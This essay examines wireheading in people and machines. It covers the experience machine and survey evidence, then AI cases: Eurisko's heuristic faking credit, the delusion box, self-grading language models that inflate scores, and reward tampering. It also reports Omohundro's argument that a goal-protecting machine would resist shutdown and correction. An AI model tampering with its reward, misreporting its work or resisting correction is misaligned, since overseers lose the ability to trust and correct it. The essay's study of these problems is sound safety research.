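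The popular picture of a wirehead comes largely from the American science fiction writer Larry Niven. In his story *Death by Ecstasy* (1969), a man has starved to death with a current running into the pleasure centre of his brain, apparently because he couldn't bear to stop. In *The Ringworld Engineers* (1980), the hero is addicted to the current and gives it up. Niven's wireheads feel real ecstasy, but some actual electrodes may produce mostly "wanting" without "liking". Someone who expected bliss and got only wanting would have an obvious complaint. It is harder to say what would be wrong with a wire that worked as Niven imagined.

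### Defeating the purpose of reward

A common objection is that wireheading defeats the purpose of reward. It does defeat the evolutionary purpose, since a person in a tank leaves no descendants. But this gives him a reason to stay out only if people ought to use their pleasures for whatever those pleasures evolved to do. That principle would also count against contraception and make a man who fathered hundreds of children through sperm banks a model to follow, and hardly anyone accepts it.

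Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) that natural selection selected only for reproductive success but produced people who care about many things. We can keep caring about those things without caring about reproductive success. For example, curiosity may have evolved because knowledge helped people find food, but a mathematician who enjoys proving a theorem that will never help anyone find food isn't making a mistake.

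We can still learn something useful from evolutionary history, because much of what kept our ancestors alive also keeps us alive. A man who felt blissful whatever happened might ignore a pain in his chest. Ignoring it would be bad for him because he wants to live, and it would be just as bad if his pain had no evolutionary history. In Nozick's tank, somebody else looks after the body, so even this reason against constant bliss largely disappears.

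### Pleasure and the person's own aims

Hedonists can go further and deny that the pleasure itself is false. Suppose an electrode made a healthy tooth ache. The pain would be a false sign of decay, but it would be real pain and would hurt as much as any other toothache. Likewise, if pleasure is good because of how it feels, pleasure from a wire is as genuine as any other, even though the information it gives about the world is false.

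John Stuart Mill, himself a hedonist, thought that some kinds of pleasure, such as those of the intellect, were better than others. A hedonist who agrees might rank the pleasure of an opera above pleasure from a wire in the brain. Crisp and Kringelbach (2017), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*, think the evidence from neuroscience counts against Mill. Food, sex, drugs, music and friends activate overlapping networks in the brain. Crisp and Kringelbach argue that the pleasure of hearing an opera is the same kind of feeling as the pleasure of drinking lemonade on a hot day, although the overall experiences are very different. If they are right, a hedonist has little reason to treat pleasure from a wire as inferior, though brain scans can't show that pleasure is the only thing worth having.

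A hedonist might still advise against plugging in. Some hedonists are also utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible for everyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that such a person should stay outside while other people are still outside, because she could help several of them plug in to a life of bliss instead of enjoying one alone.

David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, rejects the wire for a different reason. His essay *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* contrasts the uniform bliss of a wirehead with a richer kind of well-being. Engineers would raise the whole range of a person's moods, so that even a bad day felt better than a good day does now. Some things would still feel better than others, so people could go on learning, working and falling in love. Pearce also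 expects uniform bliss to die out, since contented wireheads would have little interest in raising children.

The formula for prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), shows why variation is enough for learning. Suppose engineers add a constant amount c to every reward from now on. Once the person has come to expect this, the value of every situation rises by c/(1 − γ), which is what an extra c at every future step is worth after discounting. The new error is

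δ = (r + c) + γ(V(s′) + c/(1 − γ)) − (V(s) + c/(1 − γ))

The terms containing c cancel, which leaves the original δ, so the person learns exactly as before. For example, if γ is 0.9 and c is 5, each value rises by 50, and the added terms sum to 5 + 45 − 50 = 0. Under uniform bliss, r is the same whatever the person does, so δ soon settles at zero and the person stops learning. The formula shows that Pearce's proposal is coherent, but not that a brain could stay at the higher level or that a person's feelings would follow r so closely.

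Yudkowsky objects to treating feeling as the only thing of value. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), he recalls a talk by the futurist Gregory Stock, who predicted that pills would one day replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him he would make sure never to take one. He wanted to discover something true and to enjoy discovering it, and the pill offered only the enjoyment. A similar argument on the Alignment Forum concerns love. An AI could stimulate people's brains so that they felt in love all the time, but that isn't what people value when they value love.

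Some hedonists reply that we want discoveries and real friends only because pleasure taught us to want them. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that even the wish to stay out of the machine comes from a motivational system aimed at pleasure. That may explain how the wish began, but a desire that began with pleasure can come to aim at something else. A woman may have started visiting her grandmother for the cake, and may now want her grandmother to be well even if she never sees her again.

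The same pleasure can therefore be false for one person and genuine for another, if the standard is each person's own aims. Nozick's deceived artist wants her children to love her, so her pleasure is false because they don't. Someone who wants only to feel good for an evening, and does, has got what he wanted, so his pleasure is genuine.

A person's aims can also change. Yampolskiy remarks that if nothing outside us validates our values, changing them to fit the world is as valid as changing the world to fit them. If surgeons removed a man's wish for real friends before putting him in the tank, nothing there would be fake by his own standard. But he has to decide on the operation while he still has the wish, and an agent that judges a change by its present goals would refuse.

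Nozick held that contact with reality matters whether or not we want it, so even the man who has lost the wish for it would be missing something. Hedonists hold that nothing can be bad for a person unless it affects his experience. People's intuitions don't settle this, because they depend on how one asks. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Dan Weijers (2013) reports that people confidently answer a general question about whether events they never experience can harm them, then often contradict themselves when he asks about an insult behind their back.

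### What people choose

Nozick only guessed that most people would refuse the machine. When Weijers put the original scenario to 79 first-year students, 84 per cent chose reality. Hedonists think this could be an effect of status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) describes an experiment in which students were randomly given either a mug or a chocolate bar and could then swap. Only about 10 per cent did, although many must have received the one they would not have picked. In another study, two groups of electricity customers with different levels of service chose between levels of reliability and price. About 60 per cent of each group preferred the level they already had, and only 6 per cent preferred the other group's.

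Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question to test for this bias. He asked American undergraduates to imagine learning that their life so far had been a program in an experience machine, and that they could now unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education describes three versions of the question. In one, the students were told nothing about their real life. In another, they were in reality prisoners in a maximum security jail, and in the third they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

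Weijers thought a neutral starting point would be better, so he asked students to advise a stranger called Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with most of his best experiences in the machine. Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers offered American adults a place in a machine and told some of them that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

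| Study | Situation | People | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original offer | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, real life not described | About 24 | 46% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, really a prisoner | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, really a rich artist | About 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, happier in the machine | 77 | 55% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
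| Weijers | New offer, family and friends outside | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers | New offer, family and friends in their own machines | 101 | 68% |

Far fewer people chose reality in the reversed versions. When De Brigard left real life undescribed, 54 per cent chose reality, compared with 84 per cent in Nozick's version. That is a big drop, but the estimate is rough because each group had only about 24 students. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a less fair comparison, between the 84 per cent and the 13 per cent who chose reality when real life meant prison. When De Brigard told students that their real life was nothing like the one they knew, 59 per cent stayed in the machine. In a similar test with a broader group of people, the philosopher Basil Smith found that 71 per cent stayed.

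Status quo bias probably explains only part of this. Weijers measured its effect most directly in an earlier round of surveys, where 60 per cent of students recommended the machine when Boris had spent half his life in each place, compared with 48 per cent when he had always lived in reality. The 12-point difference fell just short of statistical significance. The total gap between Nozick's scenario and the one about Boris was 40 points, and Weijers attributed the other 28 to choosing for a stranger and to removing distractions from the story.

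Those distractions matter because people don't always accept the terms of a thought experiment. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as the risk that it would break down. In earlier surveys, some people who refused the machine for themselves would still have advised a stranger to enter it, which looks like a bias. Some philosophers have argued that expert philosophers are immune to such biases, but Löhr (2018) reports evidence against this in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*. One philosopher refused the machine because a girlfriend would be sad. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46 per cent of the philosophers in Löhr's study who chose reality, and 39 per cent of the non-philosophers who did, misread the scenario or added something to it.

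Smith argued that staying with the life you know is often rational, because it contains the people you love. Weijers's 2019 survey supports him. The share who would enter the machine rose from 42 to 68 per cent when their family and friends had gone into machines too. The more obvious explanation is that people would have missed them, though some may have taken their relatives' choice as a recommendation. Weijers concludes that people matter more to us than reality does. But his machine offered convincing and even improved copies of everyone's friends, so those who refused because their real friends were outside must have wanted more than the experience of friendship, which supports Nozick.

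Rowland's result also supports Nozick. With happiness equal, 73 of 81 people told Boris to choose reality, and status quo bias can hardly explain that, since he had lived half his life in each place. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a serious mistake that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But he asked them to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A better objection is that Boris gave up no happiness by choosing reality, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism would choose it. Most people therefore seem to give reality some weight, but Rowland's survey doesn't measure how much. When the machine offered much more pleasure, about half of Weijers's students thought the pleasure was worth more than reality.

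These scenarios all offer a false world, so none is much like a wire. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven came closer in 2018 by replacing the machine with a pill that makes people feel better without changing what they perceive. Only 29 per cent were willing to enter the machine, but 53 per cent would take the pill, and 89 per cent would take a different pill that improved how well they functioned. Kelly Inglis asked people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being was plugged into a machine that gave constant pleasure like a heroin high, with no simulated world. Only 5.3 per cent thought that future worth achieving. The two studies used different questions, so we can't compare the figures directly. But they suggest that many people would accept an artificial lift in mood that left the rest of their lives unchanged, as Pearce proposes, and that very few want uniform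 bliss for everyone.

*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still attributes refusals to enter the machine to psychological biases, including risk aversion, and notes that people have found meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. Even a perfect survey would show only what people value. Most people value money, but it doesn't follow that anyone who doesn't is wrong. But hedonists who cite surveys as evidence that we care only about pleasure have to explain why so few people would choose the machine when it offers no extra pleasure.

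### Society's objection and scarcity

A society may call a reward false when the person who receives it hasn't done what the reward is meant to encourage. By this standard, a wirehead is a freeloader, because other people have to feed and care for him and he gives nothing back. This is why Yampolskiy expects the objection to wireheading to fade once machines end economic scarcity.

There is some truth in this. Most societies are much more tolerant of coffee, which helps people work, than of heroin, which often stops them. Yampolskiy also quotes an anonymous writer who suggests that wireheads might be more productive than other people, because pleasure and motivation are closely connected. If so, the economic objection could fail even without great wealth. The pain patient who stimulated herself all day became almost completely inactive, but she could turn up her pleasure whenever she liked.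 A steady lift in mood, with no button to press, might have a different effect.

But Nozick's story already removes scarcity. He tells readers that nobody outside needs them and that they should ignore the question of who will service the machines. Weijers's students refused anyway. Rowland told people to disregard the effects on Boris's family and on society, and nine in ten still preferred reality for him. Some of them may have kept worrying about effects they were told to ignore, but it is unlikely that so many were thinking only of those effects.

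Wealth also can't replace everything a wirehead stops giving to others. Machines could have cooked and cleaned for the pain patient's family, but the family would still have missed her. Some of Yampolskiy's other examples of counterfeit utility would remain harmful in a rich society. People would have less reason to forge money, but a surgeon who had bought her exam results would still endanger her patients.

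Abundance might even add to the worry. If machines produced everything, people in permanent bliss would depend entirely on whoever controlled the machines and would be unable to notice if something went wrong. According to the Alignment Forum, an AI programmed simply to increase human happiness might wirehead people without their consent. Yampolskiy himself describes machines that make people perfectly content with the world as it is because this is easier than improving it.

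Such a society would have much less reason to stop an adult with no dependants who freely chose the wire, even if his friends thought he was wasting his life. It would still have to make sure he could change his mind. Users of Nozick's first machine came out every two years to choose again, but that protects them only if they can think clearly while they are out. When the pain patient kept changing her mind about the stimulator, her family had to decide which request to respect.

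## Machines that can set their own score

A computer program can have a false reward without feeling anything. Its reward signal is a number, and a program that can change the number may no longer have to do the task the number is meant to reward. One of the first programs to change its own reward was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat of Stanford University began developing in the late 1970s to make discoveries in fields such as mathematics, chip design and war games.

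Eurisko worked with rules of thumb called heuristics. One heuristic, for example, was to generalize any operation that had often succeeded. The program could also write new heuristics and change old ones. It gave each heuristic a score called Worth, up to 1,000, and recorded which heuristic had produced each new idea.

In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat described a heuristic, H59, whose Worth score quickly reached 999. At first he couldn't see what H59 was doing so well. Then he found that whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers. The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, wrote that the heuristic "had learned how to cheat". Eurisko made new heuristics largely by altering old ones, and it favoured those with high scores, so a heuristic that raised its own score would survive even if nothing in the program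 planned to cheat.

Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small part of the program that the heuristics could not modify. The protected code was useful because, like the gut's check on sweet taste, it was independent of what it checked.

Yampolskiy also quotes Lenat as saying that Eurisko, when left running overnight, had often shut itself off by morning. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. This change made success easier to achieve, whereas H59 had forged a record of success, but neither produced the discoveries Lenat wanted.

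### The chess machine and its counter

Lenat's solution was to prevent the program from altering the score. Omohundro doubted that this would stop a much more intelligent machine, which would try to get around any barrier. He proposed giving the machine a goal that it couldn't achieve by changing the score.

Omohundro's example is a chess machine with a counter in its memory that records how many games it has won. Suppose the machine has one day and can either play chess or write a large number into the counter.

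| Plan for the day | Counter at the end | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Play chess | 50 | 50 |
| Rewrite the counter | 1,000,000 | 0 |

A machine told to make the counter as large as possible should rewrite the counter, but a machine told to win games should play them. Before acting, the second machine would use its model of the world to predict what it would do after rewriting the counter. It would win no games, so the plan would score zero by its current goal. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Omohundro concludes that such a machine would work hard to prevent itself from wireheading.

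He thought that machines would generally protect their goals, with a few odd exceptions. For example, a machine might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show this to its rivals, because a threat to retaliate is more convincing if the machine would really carry it out.

Omohundro expected the same foresight to make the chess machine resist being switched off, because a machine that is off wins no games. It would also have a reason to stop its designers from correcting a goal they had got wrong.

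His argument also depends on the machine correctly representing what a game of chess is and what counts as winning. A machine can observe a win only through signals, such as the position of the pieces or a message that its opponent has resigned, and someone must specify which facts those signals stand for. Even a machine that understood winning perfectly might choose to play a million games against a program that always resigns. The counter would be accurate, but the designers would still be unhappy with the result.

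### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked what would happen if an agent's goal depended only on what it observed. They placed a delusion box between an imaginary agent and the world, so that the agent could choose what it observed. They considered four kinds of agent, all with unlimited computing power.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
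|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward it observes | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached a goal | Produces those observations sooner than real work could |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its observations | Makes its observations easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its environment | Does not use it consistently, because invented observations teach it little |

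The reinforcement learning agent starts out unsure whether the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and suppose honest work would yield an average reward of 0.6 out of a possible 1. Using the box is worth at least P × 1, because the box gives the full reward if it exists. Not using it is worth at most P × 0.6 + (1 − P) × 1, which assumes that honest work would yield the full reward if there were no box. If P is 0.8, using the box is worth at least 0.8 and leaving it alone is worth at most 0.48 + 0.2 = 0.68. The agent will therefore use the box by the time P passes 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 0.71.

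Ring and Orseau compare this agent to a drug user, except that it can still see the rest of the world clearly and reason about it, because it only has to falsify the part of each observation that contains the reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they blind themselves to the world.

A wirehead that can foresee threats to its reward could be dangerous. Ring and Orseau next imagined that the environment could rewrite the agent's code, for instance by replacing it with a simpler program that no longer sets its reward to the maximum. Under the conditions they describe, the best strategy for a reinforcement learning agent with a delusion box is the same as for an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. Yampolskiy suggests that such a machine might kill people to stop them from interfering with its reward, and might also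 turn as much matter as it could into memory to store an ever larger score.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, is more reassuring. It suggests that a reinforcement learning agent that hijacks its own reward may never become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its own hardware. That was a fair description of the reinforcement learning programs of the time, but nothing about reinforcement learning prevents an agent from modeling itself, and Ring and Orseau's warning applies to one that does.

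### Agents that value states of the world

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed agents that judge possible futures by their present utility function, a rule that gives each future a score. Such an agent could rewrite the function so that everything scored highly, but its present function would give that plan a low score. Tampering with its sensors would not help either, according to Dewey, because the agent would remember doing so, and a properly designed utility function would then treat their readings as unreliable.

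Since designers may not know how to write such a function, Dewey suggested letting the agent learn it. The agent begins with many possible utility functions and revises the probability of each as it gathers evidence. It then chooses the action with the highest expected score:

expected score = Σ P(U) × U(outcome)

Here U is one of the possible utility functions, P(U) is the probability that it is the right one given what the agent has seen, and Σ means adding up the results for all of them. Suppose a cleaning robot assigns a 90 per cent probability to people wanting clean floors and 10 per cent to their wanting a low reading on its dirt sensor. Covering the sensor scores 0 on the first function and 1 on the second, for an expected score of 0.1. Cleaning fairly well scores 0.8 on both, for an expected score of 0.8, so the robot cleans. But if it had learned the opposite probabilities, covering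 the sensor would score 0.9, and the robot would do that instead. Yampolskiy objects that the agent may learn to value the wrong thing, as this robot would.

Some critics thought that Dewey had only renamed the problem. In an online discussion of his paper (Tyler and Welch, 2011), Curt Welch complained that Dewey was really describing reinforcement learning machines without mentioning the field. The objection has some merit, because any real machine needs hardware to calculate the expected score, and one could describe that hardware as producing rewards and the rest of the machine as trying to get them.

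But calculating a score is different from trying to make the calculation come out high. A shopper who adds up prices on a calculator to spend less money gains nothing by making it display a smaller total. Dewey's agent likewise uses its calculation to compare possible futures. Welch's objection is more serious for a machine that learns by trial and error, because anything that changes its score may also change what it does next.

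Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, worked out a similar design in more detail. His agent first learns a model of the world, then calculates utility from the state of the model instead of directly from its observations. He got the idea from thinking about his dogs. He couldn't see them but was confident that they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared about how they were, not about what he could see. Watching a film changed what he saw but not what he believed about them.

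To show why this agent would refuse the delusion box, Hibbard described a tiny world of three true-or-false variables. The agent sees two of them, and its utility is 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. The variables usually repeat a fixed pattern, so the agent can work out the hidden one from the other two, but at each step the pattern has a 1 per cent chance of being disturbed.

The delusion box would let the agent choose what it sees, but this wouldn't make its guesses correct. Its last real observations would become less useful over time. The chance that nothing has disturbed the pattern is 0.99ⁿ after n steps, which is about 61 per cent after 50 steps and 37 per cent after 100. The agent therefore does better if it keeps looking at the world.

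Hibbard admits that this is an example, not a general proof. The argument also fails in a perfectly predictable world, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything. And the designers have to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, so the description may later match the wrong thing in that model. Hibbard's example of a goal is that John Smith should be healthy. If the agent matched this description to Smith's medical record, it could improve its score by editing the record.

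In his later note on wireheading, Hibbard accepts that his agent needs an accurate model, but says that an agent without one would have simpler and more serious problems. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a good answer to worries about inaccurate models in general, but an agent could have a perfect model of both John Smith and his medical record and still have the wrong one as its goal.

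Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter tried another design in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their agent treats reward as evidence about what is valuable, and a constraint rules out actions that would corrupt this evidence. They tested it in a toy world with 20 states, which combined five real situations with four ways of perceiving reward. One was accurate, one reversed the reward, one always showed −3 and one always showed the maximum, 3. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose a state that showed 3. Under most settings, the constraint allowed Everitt and Hutter's agent to choose only states in which it perceived reward correctly. The exceptions matter because a real machine would face vastly more than 20 states.

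### Whether one mistake would be enough

Yampolskiy reported in 2014 that most researchers in the field had come to believe that sufficiently intelligent machines would choose not to wirehead. To illustrate why, he quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi, who doesn't want people killed and so would refuse a pill that made him want to kill them. Yampolskiy replies that Gandhi knows what this pill does, while a real agent is more like someone who finds an unlabelled pill and has to predict its effects.

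He argues that an agent that is right about 99 per cent of possible changes to its reward function will still get one decision in a hundred wrong. A superintelligent machine makes trillions of decisions a second, so he concludes that it will "go astray as soon as it is turned on".

If each decision has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of getting all n decisions right is 0.99ⁿ. That is 37 per cent for 100 decisions and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000. But hardly any of a machine's trillions of decisions would be about changing its own goals, and it could refuse to make any such changes. A wrong decision may also be harmless, for example if the machine rejects a change that would have been an improvement.

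The errors may not be independent either. A machine that uses the same method for every decision will tend to be right or wrong about similar cases together, which makes long runs without an error more likely than the formula gives. The error rate also doesn't have to stay at 1 per cent. If each change halved the chance of error in the next by making the machine a better judge, the total risk would be at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 per cent, however many changes it made.

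Some errors can also be reversed. Eurisko once produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to eliminate it early, which solved the problem. A more careful machine could test each change on a copy of itself first.

Yampolskiy's argument is stronger for errors that change an agent's goals. An agent with a new goal will use it to judge any proposal to restore the old one, and will usually reject the proposal. Omohundro's reason for expecting machines to protect their goals therefore applies to mistaken goals too. To have a 99 per cent chance of making a million changes without one such error, a machine would need an error rate of about one in 100 million. Yampolskiy hasn't shown that every self-improving machine would go wrong at once, but being right most of the time is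 clearly not enough for a machine that often rewrites itself. Most such errors would probably give the machine some other unwanted goal rather than turn it into a wirehead.

He also suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design might decide that its real purpose is to fulfil goals in general, and then give itself easy ones. But learning what it was built for wouldn't make that the agent's aim, any more than learning about natural selection makes people aim to reproduce.

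Yampolskiy then considers why some people wirehead if intelligent agents wouldn't. He answers that people have no fixed goal, so wireheading is as valid as anything else for someone without a purpose. He thinks that people with a great cause, such as Gandhi, are less likely to use drugs, and that people who lose a purpose, for example when a child dies, are more likely to. Some of this is plausible, but he chose the examples to fit, and a grieving parent could turn to drugs because of the pain rather than the loss of purpose.

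The explanation also fails for people who have a goal and wirehead anyway. The pain patient sometimes wanted to stop, and many smokers sincerely want to quit but still light the next cigarette. In both cases, repeated reward has strengthened a behaviour that the person's goals don't control.

### Reward that shapes an agent without becoming its aim

The arguments so far mostly treat reward as something an agent is trying to get. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, challenged this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reward in training mainly strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to it, and need not make the agent care about reward.

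A common training method called REINFORCE shows what he means. After each action, it changes the program's internal settings, θ, by

Δθ = α(r − b)∇log π(a)

Here a is the action the program took, and π(a) is the probability the program gave it. ∇log π(a) is the direction of change in the settings that makes the action more likely. The reward is r, the baseline b is the average of recent rewards, and α controls the size of the change. If b is 0.6, a reward of 1 makes r − b equal to +0.4 and the action becomes more likely, while a reward of 0.2 makes it −0.4 and the action becomes less likely.

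This formula contains no instruction to value r. It also applies only to actions the program has tried. If a robot has always earned its reward by picking up litter, the formula will have strengthened whatever makes it pick up litter. If the robot could also raise its reward by editing a file, but never tried this in training, the formula would never have strengthened file editing. Turner therefore thought an agent trained by reward would probably not end up seeking reward above all else.

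His argument is weaker for an agent that finds the file by accident during training, since one success makes another attempt more likely. It is also weaker for an agent that can figure out how its training works. Ajeya Cotra, another AI safety researcher, argued in the same year that a capable model might learn to do whatever gets a high score, including deceiving the people who set the score. Turner shows that training doesn't inevitably produce reward-seeking, but not that reward-seeking is unlikely in every system.

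Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, made a related comparison with the human brain in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). In his account, the hypothalamus and brainstem supply much of the reward signal, and the cortex and striatum learn from it. Thoughts that are active when reward arrives become more attractive. A child eating cake is thinking about cake, not about her reward signal, so she learns to like the idea of cake.

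This would explain why an adult can know that heroin is intensely rewarding and feel little temptation to try it. Her brain has learned to value her health and her family, but has never received a reward from heroin. If she tried it, her brain could learn to value heroin too. Byrnes concludes that a machine that learned like a brain could wirehead, but would not inevitably do so. A machine that could see its own reward number might be more likely than a child to learn to value the number itself.

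### Agents with a reset button

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) called for more realistic experiments with delusion boxes. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), Metoyer ran one that separates what a reward specifies from what an agent learns. He trained small agents in a simple computer game to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They received one reward for reaching the goal and another modelled on hunger.

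Each agent had three needs: to see new things, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slowly, and the agent received reward for reducing them, equal to the fall in the sum of their squares. Removing all three at the start therefore gave a reward of 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Growth in the needs counted against the agent, so its total gain from them over a whole game could never exceed 0.75. Researchers had hoped that a limit like this would make cheating pointless.

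Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that reset all their needs to zero. In the layouts he checked, the best strategy was to use the reset once or twice and still reach the goal. This strategy was worth at least 1.46 in total, nearly twice what an agent could get without reaching the goal. But the agents didn't learn it. Only 2 of 80 training runs with the reset solved the game, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second game, none of the 20 runs with the reset succeeded, compared with all 20 without it.

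These agents kept choosing among their seven actions almost at random, rather than pressing the button obsessively like some of Olds's rats. This was probably because the reset removed the guidance their needs were meant to provide. At the start, picking up the key relieves a need of 0.5 and earns a reward of 0.5² = 0.25. An agent acting at random presses the reset about once every seven steps, and at the slower growth rate the need grows back to only about 0.04 in that time. Picking up the key then earns about 0.002, which is too little for the agent to learn much from.

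This doesn't fully explain why the agents did worse than agents with no needs. In one comparison, 11 of 20 runs succeeded when the agent was rewarded only for reaching the goal, and 1 of 20 succeeded when it had the needs and the reset. A penalty of 0.1 for each press restored success in every run, but a penalty of 0.01 was not enough.

In this experiment, Turner was right that an agent's behaviour can differ from whatever would earn the most reward. But the difference wasn't reassuring, because access to the reward signal ruined the training even though solving the game would have earned more reward.

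### Language models that grade themselves

Language models offer a more practical test because developers increasingly use them to judge their own answers during training. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) examines what happens when a model's own grade becomes its reward.

They began with a short proof. Suppose that reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, that faking is always possible and always earns 1, and that honest work earns at most some smaller amount. Then faking is the better choice at every step. For example, if the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If honest work earns at most 0.6 per step, it is worth at most 6.

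| Plan | Calculation | Greatest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Always fake | 1/(1 − 0.9) | 10 |
| One honest step, then always fake | 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 | 9.6 |
| Always honest | 0.6/(1 − 0.9) | 6 |

The agent gives up at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 in reward by taking one honest step. This holds for any discount factor, even if only the next reward counts.

The proof is simple because it relies on strong assumptions, especially that faking is always possible. It therefore applies to a model that nobody checks. If each fake instead carried a 10 per cent chance that someone would notice and cut off all further reward, always faking would be worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3, and an agent that could earn 0.6 honestly at every step would do better to stay honest.

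Africa and Ting tested it on two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The three tasks were deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news story in one sentence. They trained the models with REINFORCE for 500 rounds under three conditions.

In the control condition, the model didn't grade itself, and its reward came from an outside score. In the "Honest" condition, the model graded its own answer, but the reward still came only from the outside score. In the "Selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was its reward. The last two conditions used the same self-grading instructions, so any difference between them must come from whether the model's grade determined its reward.

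The clearest result came from Llama's summaries. When Llama's own grade set the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was only about 0.05. With outside grading, both were about 0.20. Accuracy here measures how much of a summary's wording matches a reference summary, not the share of summaries that were right.

The models also overrated themselves when their grades didn't count. On summaries, the average grade was about 0.55 above accuracy in the Honest condition and about 0.92 above it in the Selfgrade condition, so more than half of the inflation occurred without any reward for it. On arithmetic and film reviews, where it is clear whether an answer is right, the models barely inflated their grades unless the grade set the reward. Even then, the inflation on film reviews was only about 0.20.

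Llama mostly stopped doing the tasks properly when it could grade itself, but Mistral still got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models might treat good work and false grades as two separate sources of reward. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit arithmetic and nothing in the training made it stop. In the Selfgrade condition, a correct answer earned no reward unless it led the model to give itself a higher grade.

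For the same reason, the experiment doesn't show that either model was aiming for reward. A model that sometimes gives itself high grades will do so more often if REINFORCE rewards it for them. That fits Turner's account, but the training still produced useless summaries with excellent grades, and a developer who looked only at the reward would have thought the training had gone very well.

Africa and Ting note that they tested only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and a very simple way of cheating. Larger models might not cheat, or might cheat more subtly. Even if the grade were separated from the reward, a model that understood its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether people decided to use it.

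### Tampering with a measurement and exploiting a bad one

Africa and Ting distinguish wireheading from ordinary reward hacking, much as one reply to Armstrong distinguished reward tampering from reward gaming. Eurisko did both when its heuristic H59 falsified the record of which heuristic had made a discovery, and when it won a national tournament of the war game Traveller by exploiting badly written rules.

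Under one of these rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The score was accurate, although the trick would not help a real navy. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so by his standard the victory was genuine. The organizers wanted a realistic contest, so they changed the rules.

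The two problems need different remedies. Better rules would have stopped Eurisko's trick with the crews, but no better definition of a good discovery would have stopped H59 from adding its name. Lenat had to protect the record to prevent that. Similarly, telling a model more precisely what makes a good summary won't help if the model can still give every summary full marks.

The line between wireheading and ordinary reward hacking isn't always clear. In one case, a robot put its gripper between a camera and an object so that it seemed to be holding the object. Africa and Ting count this as ordinary reward hacking, but one could equally say that the robot interfered with the measurement. Their own experiment is also borderline, because the designers deliberately made the grade the reward, and the model didn't break into anything to change it.

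Learning to cheat at tasks can also lead a model to tamper with its own reward. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating. A small share of the time, the models then tampered with their own reward, which the training had never taught them to do.

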